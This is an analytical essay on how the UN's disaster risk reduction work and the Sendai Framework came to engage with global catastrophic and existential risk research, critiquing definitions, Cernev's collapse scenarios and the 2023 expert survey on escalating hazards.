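# Linking disaster risk reduction and the Sendai Framework to global catastrophic risk

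## What do disaster risk reduction and the study of global catastrophe have to offer each other?

Disaster risk reduction is the policy field concerned with preventing new disaster risk, reducing existing risk and strengthening resilience. It deals mainly with floods, storms, droughts, earthquakes and epidemics. A much younger field studies global catastrophic risk, the risk of a worldwide disaster of extreme severity, and existential risk, which in UN disaster publications means human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society. Its researchers work on nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid strikes, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The two fields long had little contact, but in 2022 and 2023 some of their members tried to connect them through papers that the UN's disaster office published.

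The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in Geneva, supports and monitors the Sendai Framework. UN member states adopted the framework in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015, and it runs to 2030. UNDRR often works with the International Science Council, a non-governmental body in Paris whose members include scientific unions and academies. Two organisations came from the study of global catastrophe: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works with diplomats on extreme and long-run risks.

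### What governments agreed at Sendai

The Sendai Framework is voluntary, so a government that misses its targets breaks no treaty. Member states set four priorities and seven global targets. The priorities are to understand disaster risk, govern it better, invest in resilience, and prepare to respond and rebuild more safely. The targets call for fewer deaths, fewer people affected, lower economic losses and less damage to infrastructure, along with more national and local strategies, more support for developing countries and wider access to early warnings.

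Countries measure their progress with indicators from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). For mortality, they aim for fewer deaths per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would add 10,000 deaths per 100,000, far more than better flood warnings could prevent. But if no such event happened, governments could meet the target without having considered the possibility.

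Paragraph 15 of the Sendai Framework covers "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent, sudden and slow-onset" disasters, whether they come from "natural or man-made hazards" or from "related environmental, technological and biological hazards and risks". This wording includes engineered pandemics and accidents with new technologies, and it sets no upper limit on severity. However, the agreed terminology defines a large-scale disaster as one that affects a society and requires "national or international assistance". This suggests smaller events, since a catastrophe that hit every country at once would leave no unaffected country to send help.

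### Is nuclear war a disaster hazard?

What the two fields can offer each other depends on what the UN means by "hazard". The terminology that the General Assembly adopted in February 2017 defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Governments attached an annotation under which the term "does not include the occurrence or risk of armed conflicts". Without that annotation, the definition would easily cover a nuclear exchange. The exclusion also appears on UNDRR's *Definition* page for the word.

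Later, however, a technical working group put armed conflict on the list of 302 hazards it drew up for UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020), a joint project with the International Science Council. The group knew that the subject was sensitive and that the Sendai Framework does not mention armed conflict. It pointed out that some member states were already reporting such hazards through the Sendai monitoring system, and that the World Health Organization and the Red Cross federation had definitions that covered them. It also listed the misuse of nuclear weapons as a technological hazard. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) shortens the list to 282 hazards but still includes international armed conflict and "nuclear agents".

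The expert list does not override the agreed definition, because UNDRR offered it as an optional reference for countries. UNDRR lists nuclear war as a hazard, but governments have kept it outside the terms of the framework, so the Sendai process is a poor place to work on preventing it. The exclusion covers the occurrence and risk of armed conflict but does not mention the failed harvests that might follow. A country could build up food reserves under the Sendai Framework to prepare for a volcanic eruption that dims the sun, and the same reserves would feed people after a nuclear war.

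### How large is a global catastrophe?

Researchers have never agreed on a threshold for global catastrophe. In their 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as a global catastrophe. A more common threshold today is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) adopted the 10% figure in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note published by UNDRR, but called it arbitrary. Luke Kemp of CSER and others have proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a threshold high enough to separate unprecedented events from those that people have already lived through.

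COVID-19 gives these numbers some scale. Stauffer and colleagues put its toll at 6 to 20 million deaths.

| Threshold | Deaths, in a world of 8 billion | Multiple of COVID-19's toll |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million (or $10 trillion in damage) | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 10% of humanity | 800 million | 40 to 133 |
| 25% of humanity (Kemp and others) | 2 billion | 100 to 333 |

On the higher estimate, the pandemic was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's measure, but on the lower estimate it qualifies only if the economic damage was large enough. By the 10% measure, it was about 40 to 130 times too small. The briefing note's figure of "at least 100 times larger than COVID-19" fits only the low end of its own range. The choice of threshold matters when people from the two fields talk to each other, because a disaster official who hears "global catastrophe" may well think of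 COVID-19 while the researcher means something dozens of times worse.

### How disaster researchers build up risk

Disaster researchers do not treat a dangerous event and a risk as the same thing. In the terminology of the UN General Assembly, disaster risk is a potential loss over a given period, and it depends on four things:

risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity)

Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability means the conditions that make them more likely to be harmed, and capacity means the strengths and resources a society can use to manage the danger. A magnitude 9 earthquake in an empty desert, to use UNDRR's example, is an enormous hazard but not a disaster. Building a city there would create exposure, and building it badly would also increase vulnerability, even though the earthquake would be the same size.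 Governments can do little to prevent earthquakes, but they can lower the risk by reducing exposure and vulnerability.

The model is most useful for events with few or no recorded losses. For floods that recur every few years, statisticians can relate past frequency and intensity to past losses and project the result forward. Rare events provide too little data for this method. UNDRR argued in 2020 that analysts can estimate the risk of such events only if they understand how hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity combine. Catastrophe researchers therefore have good reason to take an interest in the model, since there is no loss record for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

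Catastrophe researchers who borrow the disaster field's model of hazard, exposure and vulnerability face two difficulties. First, hazард and vulnerability are hard to separate once human activity counts as a hazard. Someone who plans for earthquakes would call a failing power grid a vulnerability, while the engineer who runs the grid would call it a hazard. Second, the UN's catalogue of hazards is much narrower than the theory behind it. The 2020 working group left out compound and cascading hazards, classed climate change as a driver of risk rather than a hazard, and excluded a global financial crisis as too complex to define. Five years later, UNDRR and ISC conceded that nobody had done comparable work on exposure and vulnerability. The UN has therefore standardised only the hazard part of the model, and catastrophe researchers already had plenty of hazards to study.

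### What catastrophe researchers took up

Early writing on global catastrophe mostly traced the consequences of a single event. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a typical chain in which nuclear war causes firestorms, the firestorms put soot into the stratosphere, and famine follows. More recent researchers study the networks that would spread such a shock, and three papers show what they borrowed from disaster research or developed alongside it.

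In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas explicitly borrowed three concepts from disaster risk reduction. They asked what could harm humanity (the hazard), why humanity would be harmed by it (the vulnerability), and why humanity is in its path (the exposure). They worried that researchers looking for spectacular hazards would miss slower routes to catastrophe, in which weaknesses in institutions and technical systems, which they called existential vulnerabilities, accumulate until a moderate shock is enough to cause it. A policy that removes one dramatic hazard but leaves these vulnerabilities in place may do little to reduce the risk.

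Shahar Avin and others, also in 2018, sorted catastrophes by the critical system that breaks, the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and the failure to prevent or contain it. An asteroid impact, for example, wrecks one region directly. The damage spreads worldwide if the impact throws so much dust and soot into the upper atmosphere that winds carry the cloud around the planet. Sunlight then weakens, crops fail, and the food supply, the critical system in this case, breaks down. The human failure might be that nobody paid for the telescopes that would have found the asteroid in time, no agency was responsible for deflecting it, or governments stored too little food. The classification also shows what different catastrophes have in common. Asteroid strikes, huge eruptions and nuclear wars can all block sunlight and cause hunger, so a way to grow food without sunlight would help against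 each of them.

In a 2021 paper, Lara Mani of CSER and others examined moderate volcanic eruptions near places where shipping lanes, undersea cables and air routes converge, such as the Strait of Malacca. Earlier research had concentrated on the very largest eruptions, which are also the rarest. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland was modest by geological standards, but it closed much of Europe's airspace for days. The paper's argument that location can matter more than magnitude is persuasive. It is less clear that a blocked strait could cause anywhere near 800 million deaths unless many other things also went wrong.

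This did not quickly displace the older approach. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted 24 citations of the paper by Liu and his co-authors, against 1,046 for two of Bostrom's founding papers. They called the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were published many years earlier.

### The quarrel over values and models

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp were critics from inside the field. They called the older school the "techno-utopian approach" and objected to its values and its models. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a later version of their paper, traces the values to three commitments. Transhumanism finds value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, however many people share it. Strong longtermism gives the far future priority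 in at least some of today's choices.

The field's definitions reflect these commitments. Bostrom counted as existential any risk of extinction or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development, and in his typology a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity has suffered such a loss. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction through nuclear war. Few people are likely to agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the wider family to which utilitarians belong. The field's geographic concentration adds to the problem. Sundaram and Mani searched the English-language literature up to 2024 and found that authors in the United States and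 Britain accounted for 64.8% of it, and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

Cremer and Kemp criticise the older school's models for equating risk with hazard. Its best-known books discuss whether each of a short list of hazards (engineered pandemics, advanced AI, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids) could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. They also want analysts to count the response as a source of danger, a point on which they draw directly on disaster research. They write that mass panic in disasters is largely a myth, but that panic and power grabs among elites are real. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where executives had wider emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

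The disaster approach addresses the complaint about models fairly well, at least in principle. It requires analysts to look at who is exposed and why they are vulnerable, and Liu, Avin and Mani showed that analysts can do the same for extreme events, but it does not supply probabilities. Engineers know roughly how brick buildings behave in an earthquake because they have seen thousands fall. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how societies would behave if an AI system escaped control, so the model lacks that information.

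Disaster risk reduction helps less with questions of value. UNDRR's definition of existential risk covers only extinction and irreversible collapse, with no mention of "potential", and people with very different ideals can agree that both outcomes are bad. But the briefing note's definition of a global catastrophe includes "the alteration of the future trajectory of humanity" as an alternative to mass death, and somebody has to judge which alterations count. The UN terminology acknowledges that how much risk people accept depends on social, political and cultural conditions, but it does not specify whose acceptance should decide. In the Sendai process governments mostly decide, whereas Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens to have a say.

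Defenders of the older approach have several replies, some of which Cremer and Kemp set out themselves. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), deliberately left humanity's "potential" undefined, to be settled in a long collective discussion once the danger has passed. Almost everyone would reject some futures, such as a nuclear winter, so people can work to avoid them before they agree on an ideal. Ord also uses the term "risk factors" for events that make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it directly, which covers some of what the critics mean by vulnerability. Other Oxford researchers had written in 2020 that humanity needs layers of defense, including prevention, response and resilience, which counts against the charge that the whole school saw only hazards.

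Stauffer and colleagues, who collaborated in the UN project, still argued that one has to start with a hazard to find the exposures and vulnerabilities that go with it. For some hazards there may be little else to work on. If a technology could reach everyone on Earth and no society could withstand it, exposure and vulnerability are both total, and safety depends on the technology itself. The critics answer that exposure to a technology is a choice, because governments can decline to build it. Whether they will is a political question that no formula for risk can settle. The critics cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. Ord and Bostrom doubted that such restraint would work in general, and preferred to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

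### What each side stood to gain

Catastrophe researchers wanted a way to reach governments, and the UN's disaster work already had one. Countries report to UNDRR under the Sendai Framework, and the agencies that do the reporting use its terms. UNDRR and ISC report that officials and others in the Maldives matched local names for hazards to the UN list, and that the exercise contributed to the country's disaster strategy for 2024–2030. A university centre publishing in academic journals has far less reach. The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability had also been in use for decades, so researchers could use them to discuss the end of civilisation in language that civil protection agencies use regularly.

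UNDRR needed to understand worst cases better. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 had no historical precedent on that scale in the region, and people little understood the risk beforehand. UNDRR recalled that modellers then rushed to produce scenarios, many of them unrealistic because the modellers did not yet fully understand the hazard. The researchers at CSER and the Simon Institute specialised in studying events that have not happened yet.

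## How did catastrophic risk enter the UN's disaster work by 2022?

UNDRR was already writing about human extinction before the Simon Institute existed. Its *GAR 2022 Concept Note* (2020), a plan for the next edition of its flagship Global Assessment Report (GAR), warned that breaching ecological limits could have "severe (even existential)" consequences. The note cited an International Monetary Fund working paper that named human extinction as the extreme outcome of unchecked climate change, and it listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a possible contributor on decisions under uncertainty. UNDRR was concerned with ecological catastrophe and included AI in the plan as a tool for analysing risk, while CSER's researchers wanted governments to worry about AI as well.

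### Early contacts

In May 2021 Clarissa Rios Rojas spoke for CSER at the UN's science and technology forum. She asked governments to set up offices to manage future risks from technology, and to monitor how new technologies affect biodiversity. She also said that injustice and inequality drive extreme risk because they worsen climate change and conflict and leave societies more vulnerable, an argument disaster officials would have found familiar.

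CSER made a fuller case that September, to the British government. Ministers were drafting a resilience strategy that set aside "statistically unlikely" existential risks as perhaps impracticable to plan for. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, replied that small annual risks add up. One model put the yearly chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17%. Over a lifetime of 78 years, that gives

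1 − (1 − 0.0117)^78 ≈ 0.60

or a 60% chance of living through one. The figure comes from the top of the model's range and assumes that the danger never changes, and not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. But the arithmetic does show that "unlikely this year" is a poor reason to make no plans. The group also urged ministers to look at vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards. They were writing to London, so the submission is evidence of how CSER thought and not of any contact with UNDRR.

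Better evidence of contact comes from a two-day online workshop that CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ran during the institute's first year. About half of the roughly 30 participants studied existential risk, and the rest worked on risk policy in international organisations. The institute's *Update on the Simon Institute* reports that the workshop led UNDRR and the International Science Council to say they wanted to understand global catastrophic risk better. The institute's founders were appealing for about $4 million at the time, and they described their estimates of their own impact as educated guesses at best, but UNDRR did later work with both CSER and the institute. CSER also used the workshop to design an expert group drawn from several organisations, and *Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) presents that group's findings.

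It is uncertain who first persuaded UNDRR to address catastrophic risk. One contributor to an online discussion gave most of the credit to James Throup of ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and to Virginia Murray, a British public health specialist. Researchers who later wrote a report for UNDRR and the International Science Council thanked Murray for her support in drafting it, but this does not show that she was the first to persuade UNDRR. They did not thank Throup.

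The Simon Institute reported that many officials thought the proposed solutions relied on a techno-utopian outlook, which conflicted with their own idea of living within the planet's limits. Some asked why they should focus on unlikely dangers when so much of what was already happening seemed dangerous too. Researchers who wanted UNDRR to listen would therefore do well to start with the environment.

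### What UNDRR wrote in GAR2022

UNDRR released *Our World at Risk* (2022), known as GAR2022, in April 2022. Its main subject is systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one part of a connected system will spread to others, as the effects of COVID-19 spread from hospitals to supply chains and public budgets. UNDRR's press release, *Humanity's broken risk perception is reversing global progress* (2022), led instead with a projection of 1.5 disasters a day by 2030. The projection extends the trend from about 400 disasters a year in 2015 to 560 in 2030, without allowing for future climate change.

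In the report, UNDRR described ecosystems as "at risk of collapse" and said that human action was pushing the planet towards "existential and ecosystem limits". But none of the 13 chapter titles is about global catastrophe, and most of the recommendations would suit an ordinary finance or planning ministry. For example, UNDRR recommended that governments count the real costs of risk in their budgets and enrol households in flood insurance unless they opt out.

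UNDRR said that new methods cannot predict the day on which stock markets will crash or supply chains will fail, but that, given a trigger, they can predict the consequences throughout the system. This seems optimistic, because elsewhere in GAR2022 UNDRR conceded that models had an uneven record in predicting the spread of COVID-19, even though the trigger was known and data arrived daily.

### Cernev's four futures

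The most direct treatment of global catastrophe was in a separate paper, *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022), by Thomas Cernev, a researcher at CSER. It was one of the "contributing papers" on the topics of the report's chapters that UNDRR had invited from outside researchers in its *GAR 2022 Call for Papers*. UNDRR published these papers, but publication does not commit the office, let alone governments, to their conclusions.

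Planetary boundaries are limits on nine processes that keep the Earth hospitable, including climate change, freshwater use and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus into the environment. The Stockholm Resilience Centre developed the framework in 2009. Its researchers call the area within the limits a safe operating space. Beyond the limits, the risk of destabilising the planet grows, though collapse does not necessarily follow at once. Using the centre's figures from early 2021, Cernev listed one boundary as safe (the ozone layer), two in a zone of increasing risk (climate and land use) and one at high risk (nitrogen and phosphorus). The other five needed more research.

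Cernev drew two axes. One runs from a world within the planetary boundaries to a world that has crossed them or is about to. The other runs from low to high catastrophic risk, and at the high end a catastrophe is very likely or has already happened. The axes produce four scenarios:

- *Stable Earth* has low catastrophic risk and mostly intact boundaries.
- *Earth Under Uncertainty* has high catastrophic risk and mostly intact boundaries.
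- *Earth Under Threat* has low catastrophic risk, but humanity has crossed the boundaries extensively.
- *Global Collapse* combines high catastrophic risk with extensively crossed boundaries.

Cernev argued that without a change of policy, Earth Under Uncertainty and Earth Under Threat both tend towards Global Collapse, so only Stable Earth escapes it. In Earth Under Threat, he explained, feedback loops between the boundaries make a catastrophe more likely, while the quickly degrading environment causes political instability that can lead to conflict. He gave less detail on Earth Under Uncertainty, where a catastrophe would stall or even reverse progress on development, although countries would still be cooperating.

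These links are plausible, but Cernev gave them no probabilities or timescale. He wrote that the drift towards collapse is "evident" from the scenario analysis, but he had assumed that drift when he wrote the scenarios, so the analysis is not evidence for it.

The present world is also hard to place on these axes. Cernev used Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe, which COVID-19 may well have passed, and he thought humanity had probably crossed the climate boundary. A reader could conclude that the world of 2022 was already near the corner marked Global Collapse, even though governments were still meeting to discuss their disaster targets. The placement depends largely on how many boundary crossings count as "extensive", which Cernev did not specify.

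### The seven Sendai targets in each future

Cernev then asked whether governments could meet each target of the Sendai Framework in each scenario. In the table, "uncertain" stands for his middle rating, which covers both moderate and uncertain effects.

| Sendai target | Stable Earth | Earth Under Uncertainty | Earth Under Threat | Global Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | Achievable | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not achievable |
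| Fewer people affected | Achievable | Uncertain | Not achievable | Not achievable |
| Lower economic losses | Achievable | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not achievable |
| Less damage to infrastructure | Achievable | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not achievable |
| More national and local strategies | Achievable | Achievable | Achievable | Not achievable |
| More international cooperation | Achievable | Achievable | Achievable | Not achievable |
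| Wider access to early warnings | Achievable | Achievable | Achievable | Not achievable |

The results in the two outer columns follow almost directly from the definitions. In the middle columns, the targets that are set back concern losses, while those that can still be met concern what governments set up, such as a disaster strategy, which a country can write even in a very dangerous world. So if Cernev is right, governments could report good progress on three of the seven targets while the world moved towards collapse.

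The ratings are Cernev's own judgements, however. He chose each grade by considering how the scenario would affect the target, without using a model, and another expert could easily grade the middle columns differently. For example, he expected political instability and perhaps conflict in Earth Under Threat, but still rated more international cooperation as achievable in that scenario. He also graded the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development aims for 2030, and found them more achievable in Earth Under Uncertainty than in Earth Under Threat because catastrophic risks are more uncertain than planetary boundaries. This reasoning is weak, since uncertainty about how bad a nuclear war would be doesn't make ending hunger more achievable.

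The paper also describes its Global Collapse scenario inconsistently. In the text, humanity has extensively crossed the boundaries, but in the diagram of the scenarios, it has not. The diagram probably contains a copying error, because the text fits the axes and the diagram's line is identical to one in the neighbouring box. The error is unfortunate because this scenario attracted all the attention.

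### What Cernev wanted after 2030

Cernev assumed that governments would replace both the Sustainable Development Goals and the Sendai Framework when they expire in 2030. He proposed a new development goal on planetary boundaries, with a target for each of the nine boundaries. He also wanted targets on catastrophic risks that the present goals leave out, especially hostile acts and the unintended consequences of technology. He proposed that the next Sendai Framework include planetary boundaries and catastrophic risk in its targets and data collection. He gave priority to prevention because it costs less than recovery, but he also wanted a plan for responding to crossed boundaries, catastrophes and both at once.

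Cernev called these "relatively minor alterations", which underestimates the difficulty. His list of catastrophic risks includes nuclear war, but governments have excluded armed conflict from the agreed definition of "hazard". Most of the loss targets count harm after it has happened, so a target for an unprecedented catastrophe would have to measure something else, such as food reserves or laboratory safety. Cernev offered no indicators for this. His proposals on planetary boundaries had better prospects because scientists already measure many of the processes involved. UNDRR's *Thematic Study* (2022), prepared for the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework, relates the boundaries to the framework's goal in 79 pages.

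### Did UNDRR water the report down?

Few people would have heard of Cernev's paper without Byline Times' *UN Warns of 'Total Societal Collapse' Due to Breaching of Planetary Boundaries* (2022). The headline presents one researcher's scenario as the UN's position. "Total societal collapse" is Cernev's phrase, and he used it for "a possibility" in the worst of his scenarios. The British news outlet presented collapse as a finding of GAR2022 that every other outlet had missed, but its article acknowledged that UNDRR had not elaborated on global collapse in GAR2022 and had referred to Cernev's paper instead.

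Byline Times also asked whether GAR2022 had been watered down before publication. The published report keeps the ecological alarm of the 2020 plan, including the word "existential", and UNDRR published Cernev's paper with its bleakest passages intact. This makes it unlikely that the office was trying to suppress the subject. Editors may still have cut stronger material from the chapters, but only a comparison with the drafts could show whether they did.

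### Is "risk" the right idea at all?

Cernev wanted catastrophe added to the UN's targets and data. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer, two researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, doubted that the usual tools were adequate for it. Their paper, *The need for a new narrative* (2022), traced the modern concept of risk to commerce, where merchants and insurers shared losses from shipwrecks and house fires. Such losses have clear limits and a long record, but global threats have neither, and experts disagree even about how to describe them. The standard methods also handle sudden shifts badly and tend to ignore outliers such as global catastrophes.

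*The need for a new narrative* was almost certainly written for GAR2022. IIASA's catalogue does not name that report, but it lists the paper as a UNDRR "contributing paper" from 2022, the term UNDRR used for the papers it commissioned for GAR2022.

Hanger-Kopp and Handmer suggested relying more on precaution, fixed limits and qualitative methods such as storytelling. They argued that better numbers do not necessarily lead to action. Climate scientists, for example, called for urgent cuts in emissions in 1990, and decades of further measurement have not ended the argument. Cernev's paper partly fits this advice, since it uses planetary boundaries, which are limits, and qualitative scenarios. The CSER evidence to the British government fits it less well, because it gives a yearly probability of nuclear war, the kind of number Hanger-Kopp and Handmer distrust.

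Their case against false precision is strong, but their claim that existential risks "cannot, by definition, be traded off against other objectives" is weaker. A government with one budget has to choose between pandemic defences and asteroid telescopes, which both address existential risks. Even a rough estimate of likelihood would help it choose, but a rule against trade-offs would not.

### A voice from the global South

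Catastrophic risk is harder to prioritise for a country that cannot yet warn its people of floods. Rios Rojas (2022), *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER*, addressed this problem in a session on hazards beyond natural ones at UNDRR's Global Platform, a large conference on disaster risk in Bali in May 2022. As a Peruvian, she granted that people in the global South have more urgent problems, and that risks from AI or synthetic biology seem "just too far away from our frontiers". But she said that if they ignored those risks now, their voices would be absent when others decided how to regulate them.

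She gave the example of Gato, a new DeepMind AI model that could perform about 600 tasks. Some scientists saw it as a step towards AI with general, human-like abilities, but others disagreed. She thought it showed how far policy had fallen behind technology.

She is right that timing matters, because the people who attend early meetings choose the terms and the agenda, and latecomers usually have to argue within them. Her reply is less convincing about power. A seat at a UN conference gives Peru no control over a laboratory in London, and the companies and governments that build AI may make the important rules elsewhere. Most countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, one of Rios Rojas's own examples, but having a voice there does not achieve much when the body is so weak that, by her account, it had a staff of three.

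The reply also leaves priorities open, since it gives a country a reason to send someone to the meeting but not to move money from flood warnings to AI. But most of what Rios Rojas asked for in Bali was cheap: worst-case exercises and diplomatic support for a scientific advisory board at the convention. A poor country could agree to both without neglecting flood protection. For anything more expensive, her 2021 argument about inequality is stronger, because clinics and food reserves that protect people from ordinary disasters would also help them through some global ones.

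## What did the UN's 2023 studies say about AI and other extreme hazards?

By March 2023, UNDRR had posted online a study of existential risk that focused mainly on AI and biotechnology. Maxime Stauffer, chief executive of the Simon Institute, wrote it with others for the Midterm Review, the UN's assessment of the first half of the Sendai Framework. Stauffer also led the briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, which followed in September.

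### Does the Sendai Framework cover existential risk?

In its summary of *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), UNDRR called a worldwide worst case "increasingly likely and driven by technological development", but gave no probability. UNDRR wrote that the risks of new technologies used to be small compared with their benefits, but that this is no longer true because technology now changes so fast that governments struggle to keep up.

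UNDRR also stated that the Sendai Framework covers both technological hazards and existential risk. It is clearly right about technological hazards, which the framework names. The claim about existential risk is an inference from the framework's lack of an upper limit on severity, which doesn't mean that governments agreed to plan for extinction. The inference is weakest for nuclear war, because governments excluded armed conflict. The study was a submission to the Midterm Review, so it doesn't show that governments shared this reading.

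Stauffer presented the argument on 4 May 2023, two weeks before the review's high-level meeting, at an online workshop held by Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), an international research programme. According to IRDR's *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023), he called reactive governance the "core vulnerability", because regulation develops more slowly than data about risks and much more slowly than technology. Disaster officials know the term, and if slow government is a vulnerability, a country can reduce it even when it has no control over the technology. He proposed three improvements to how countries carry out the Sendai Framework, with particular attention to technological hazards.

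He also described a danger from AI that involves no weapon. Societies coordinate through shared knowledge, which they exchange through language. AI could change how people use knowledge and how information spreads, and he thought this might escalate into an existential risk if governance failed. A misinformed society might handle a pandemic badly, but the several further steps from there to extinction or irreversible collapse need explaining.

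Later assessments support the claim about slow regulation. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, said in its survey of AI and biology for the winter of 2025–2026 that advances were "outpacing governance frameworks and safety measures". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported broad agreement among experts from universities, industry and government that AI and advances in biology are reshaping biological risk. But slow regulation is weak evidence of how large the danger is, because governments can also be slow to regulate lesser dangers.

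### How the briefing note came about

Stauffer and colleagues wrote their briefing note partly in response to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had called in 2021 for extreme risks to be better defined and identified. The seven authors came from UNDRR, the International Science Council, CSER, the Simon Institute and University College London. One of them, Jenty Kirsch-Wood, headed UNDRR's work on global risk, so UNDRR was much more closely involved than in Cernev's paper on global collapse. The Simon Institute, which campaigns for governments to take extreme risks seriously, paid for the literature review and the survey and supplied two of the authors. That is a good reason to check how the authors reached their findings, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

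The studies drew on Sundaram and Mani's review of the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk, two online consultations with experts, and a survey. In September 2022, the experts challenged the approach and helped refine the survey, and in March 2023 they commented on its results. In the survey, specialists from groups linked to UNDRR judged which of the 302 hazards in the Hazard Information Profiles could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The analysis includes 254 of the responses, of which only about 1% came from the Middle East and North Africa.

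The profiles are the UN's standard descriptions of hazards. Each contains a definition, and many cover ways to measure the hazard, relevant treaties and examples of its effects. UNDRR explained in 2020 that, to be listed, a hazard had to be able to affect a community, be measurable in space and time, and be something people could act on before and after it struck. The experts who compiled the list left each country or organisation to set its own priorities, whereas Stauffer and his co-authors picked out ten hazards for the whole world.

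| Type of hazard | Number in the profiles | Chosen for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | None |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | None |
| Geological | 35 | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Environmental | 24 | None |
| Chemical | 25 | None |
| Biological | 88 | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | 53 | Nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause; radioactive materials; breakdowns of infrastructure such as power and communications; dangers from the Internet of things |
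| Societal | 8 | International armed conflict; environmental degradation from conflict |

Antimicrobial resistance means that microbes survive drugs that used to kill them, and the Internet of things is the network of physical devices connected online. Asteroids are missing, although catastrophe researchers have studied them for decades. The authors do not explain whether this is because the experts disagreed about asteroids or because too few answered.

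### How many experts make 100%?

The authors chose the ten hazards with the highest agreement, which they calculated from the answers for each hazard:

agreement = yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

For international armed conflict, 26 experts said it could escalate and none said it could not, which gives 100%. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, which gives 49%. The study excluded any hazard with fewer than five answers. It called the hazards with the highest percentages the "most reported", which is misleading because more experts said yes to flash floods than to armed conflict.

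A simple percentage doesn't account for sample size, so five yes answers out of five also score 100%. Statisticians allow for small samples with a 95% confidence interval, whose lower bound is roughly the lowest level of agreement among all such experts that would fit the answers received. When all *n* people in a sample agree, the exact lower bound is 0.025^(1/*n*). The first two rows of the table below are invented examples, and the others come from the survey.

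| Yes answers | Agreement | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% |
| 26 of 26 (armed conflict) | 100% | 87% |
| 38 of 77 (flash floods) | 49% | 38% |

A score of five out of five is therefore consistent with an evenly split profession. It would still rank above 18 out of 20, which is much better evidence of agreement. A long list makes the problem worse. If experts were evenly divided on each of 100 hazards and five of them answered on each, about three hazards would score 100% by chance. Ranking by the lower bound would have largely solved this problem.

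The result for armed conflict holds up well. The other nine may too, but Stauffer and colleagues gave the number of answers only for armed conflict and flash floods, so readers cannot tell which choices are based on answers from five or six people. The calculation also assumes a random sample of experts, but these experts chose to answer a survey from a UN network, so the real uncertainty is greater.

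### Could algae cause a global catastrophe?

The experts judged only whether a hazard could escalate, so even perfect agreement among them would not show that it is severe. The score combines their answers and does not measure how likely the escalation is or how many people would die. Some experts may also have understood "escalate" loosely. Half the people who answered on flash floods said that one could escalate, but they probably did not all mean that it could lead to the death of a tenth of humanity.

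Harmful algal blooms are the best test of whether the hazards on the list belong there. According to Stauffer and colleagues, blooms are becoming more frequent, severe and widespread, partly because of climate change and fertiliser runoff. They can strip water of oxygen, kill fish and poison people who eat shellfish. These are serious problems for fishing communities, and Stauffer and colleagues warn of "a major environmental crisis". But they don't explain how blooms could cause 800 million deaths, which their own 10% threshold requires. Food supplies far beyond seafood would have to collapse. Until somebody explains how that could happen, the inclusion of blooms on the list is weak evidence that they meet the threshold.

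Other entries differ greatly in scale. The authors cite an estimate that the famine after a nuclear war could kill up to 5 billion people. For antimicrobial resistance, they cite 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019, and at that rate it would take about 160 years to reach 800 million. Resistance might do more harm by making some future epidemic untreatable, which would make it more a hazard that worsens pandemics than a separate route to catastrophe. The authors say the order of their list doesn't indicate importance, but a ministry with a limited budget would need the hazards ranked.

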